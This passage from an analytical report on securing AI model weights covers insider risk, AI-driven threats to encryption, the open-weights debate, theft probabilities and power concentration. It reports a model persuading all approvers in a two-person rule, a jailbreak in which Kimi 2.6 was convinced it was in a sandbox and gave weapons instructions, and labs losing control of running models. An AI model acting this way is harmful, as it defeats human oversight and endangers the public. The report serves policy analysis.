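A company can reduce this risk by giving fewer people access and requiring two of them for every sensitive action. The table is based on the illustrative assumption that each person has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of helping a thief.

| People with access | Chance that at least one helps | Chance that at least two help |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
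| 100 | 63 per cent | 26 per cent |

The yearly risk is far lower with 20 people and a two-person rule than with 100 people who can each act alone. A persuasive model would weaken this protection because it could try to persuade all 20 people at once, with a different story for each, so their failures would no longer be independent. A company could assign the second approval to someone who never talks to the model and can check the request against other records.

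### What the encryption warning means for weights

Encryption protects stored weights, transfers between data centres and the signed records used in attestation. If AI made encryption easy to break, several defences could fail together.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies, along with advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. However, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in a joint statement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems.

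Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements answer different questions. Well-implemented encryption still works today, but spies are already storing encrypted data that they hope to read once they have better methods or a quantum computer.

Few people know what the companies found. A US official said the NSA's warning did not concern the discovery Anthropic had published that week, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something and called it "a big deal".

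Anthropic's published result concerned the mathematical problems behind post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The result is awkward because the NSA wants everyone to adopt this encryption quickly. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that Anthropic says its results have no practical consequences for today's systems.

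Povolny advises companies to ask how long each kind of data has to stay secret. Model weights may need to stay secret for a few years at most. A spy who recorded an encrypted transfer of weights in 2026 and decrypted it in 2031 would have a five-year-old model. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best proprietary ones, much better models would be free by then. Diplomatic cables and weapon designs can stay sensitive for decades, so they are in greater danger from spies who store encrypted data to decrypt later.

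A method that worked immediately would be much worse for a developer, because an attacker might forge a login or the signature on a software update and pass as a trusted system. The NSA advises organisations to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix at once. A developer could also carry weights between sites on physical drives, or encrypt them with two unrelated methods so that a thief would have to break both.

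Repairs across the economy will be slow. ITPro cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of companies were on course to make the change in time, and the White House has given federal agencies until 2035. The three agencies expect criminals and hostile states to get these AI capabilities too, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

The discoveries themselves are also worth stealing, and may be short enough to slip past a limit on outgoing data.

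### If closed models will leak anyway

Some supporters of open weights think secrecy is the wrong goal. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's practice of publishing its models partly by arguing that adversaries would steal closed ones anyway.

Even if he was right about theft, a company may still lose something by publishing. A spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, which keeps it from criminals and terrorists, while publication gives it to all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about public release than about theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely to build biological weapons. They propose that countries agree not to release models with the skills of an expert virologist.

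If a closed model had a 30 per cent chance of being stolen over its useful life, publishing it would raise an adversary's chance of getting it to 100 per cent. Zuckerberg's argument holds only if theft is nearly certain to happen soon and the thief is the adversary the company most wants to stop.

The industry letter of July 2026 makes a better case because it doesn't depend on theft. Its signatories asked policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, while admitting that they carry "real and distinct risks". They argued that outsiders who can inspect a model will find and fix flaws in it.

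CBS News describes a test that supports Amodei's doubt that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard spent a week on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and persuaded it that it was in a sandbox. The model then gave instructions for making bombs and nerve agents and helped create a second assistant with fewer restrictions. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply. Moonshot could not have repaired the copies people had already downloaded anyway.

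The letter's argument that defenders need capable models is stronger. A hospital or a small software company can't get good protection from a model it isn't allowed to use. A vetted programme such as Glasswing can meet part of that need, but defenders need open weights when they can't send their data to the developer or when the developer's safeguards block the work.

As long as the best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by less than a year, a company can't keep an ability exclusive for much longer than that, however well it guards its model's weights. Guarding them does give it time to fix vulnerable software and prepare other defences. That may be enough for hacking, since a repaired flaw stays repaired, but it may not be enough for biology, because people stay vulnerable to a new pathogen until someone has developed and distributed a vaccine.

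### The chance that nobody is robbed

A control that fails eventually can still last long enough. Let *h* be the chance that a thief steals a given developer's weights in a year, *n* the number of developers and *T* the number of years. If every developer faces the same risk each year and the thefts are independent, the chance that none of them is robbed is

(1 − *h*)ⁿᵀ.

The table gives the result for five developers.

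| Yearly chance of theft per developer | No theft in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 78 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 28 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 7 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Over ten years, even a low yearly risk of theft at each company adds up to a large risk for the group. Over two years, reducing each company's yearly risk from 5 to 1 per cent raises the chance of no theft at any of them from 60 to 90 per cent. Sceptics are right that no realistic level of security will prevent theft for ever, but if it has to hold for only two years, there is good reason to pay for the improvement.

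If each of the five developers met the target in the online debate, an 80 to 90 per cent chance of withstanding a top-priority operation for two years, the chance that all five would hold out would be only 33 to 59 per cent. However, a state would have to mount five such operations, and RAND thinks the most capable states can run only a handful a year in total.

Thefts are unlikely to be independent. The developers share cloud providers, chips and software, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. In the extreme case, any theft would involve all five developers, with a 5 per cent chance of this happening each year. The chance of two years without a theft would then be 90 per cent instead of 60 per cent. A thief could also use the first stolen model to attack the remaining developers, which would make further thefts more likely.

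Developers also differ in their risk of theft. If four developers each had a 1 per cent yearly risk and a fifth had a 20 per cent risk, the chance of no theft in two years would be about 59 per cent. Eliminating the risk at the first four would raise that chance only to 64 per cent, while reducing the fifth developer's risk to 1 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent. A law that set a minimum standard for all developers would therefore do more to prevent theft than further effort by the best-protected company.

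The yearly risk of theft may also rise as the models become more valuable, attackers get better tools and developers store weights at more sites. If it were 5 per cent a year for the first five years and 10 per cent a year for the next five, the chance of no theft over the decade would be about 46 per cent. New hardware and a public security programme could lower the risk again, but most of that equipment will not be available until 2028 at the earliest.

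Nobody has measured *h*, and the absence of any known theft is weak evidence about theft by states. The formula also covers only theft of the weights, but a developer could lose control of a running model even if nobody stole its weights.

### When control succeeds

If the controls did hold, one company might gain power that nobody else could check. Cotra describes how this could happen. The leading developers are now only a few months apart, but if AI systems began to do most AI research, that gap could become a very large lead in ability. Every other defence, including other companies' models, might then be too weak. If Claude were the leading model, for example, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

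The police and the armed forces would depend on that company too. Planned Obsolescence warns that if the company's model followed the chief executive's orders rather than the law, the government would in effect be relying on double agents. The company could also keep the model to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

A state might occupy the same position. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly", in which one country could impose its will on all the others and perhaps use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent. Goldstein thinks the leading AI companies already rival states in their influence on security. He still wants them to lead the response, with common testing and an independent research centre they would fund together, because he expects Washington to be deadlocked for years.

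Aguirre expects the winner to lose control of its model, while Cotra fears that the winner will keep it. Both could be right about different periods or different people. Security that stops spies and thieves doesn't restrain the company's own executives. It may even give them more power, because fewer people know what the model can do or have the access they would need to object.

Keeping several companies at the same level would spread the power, but Cotra notes that a closer race would leave each less time for safety. She prefers two other remedies. One would require a company to sell outsiders any model it uses internally. The other would require a company to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside party would have to verify both.

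The rule on internal models would conflict with restricted release. Anthropic could not have reserved Mythos Preview for chosen partners while its own staff used it, and it would have had to sell Model 2, which it has kept entirely internal. A weaker rule could let a developer delay the sale of a dangerous model as long as independent evaluators had full access to it from the first day of internal use. The evaluators would then know what the company had, even while the model was not for sale.
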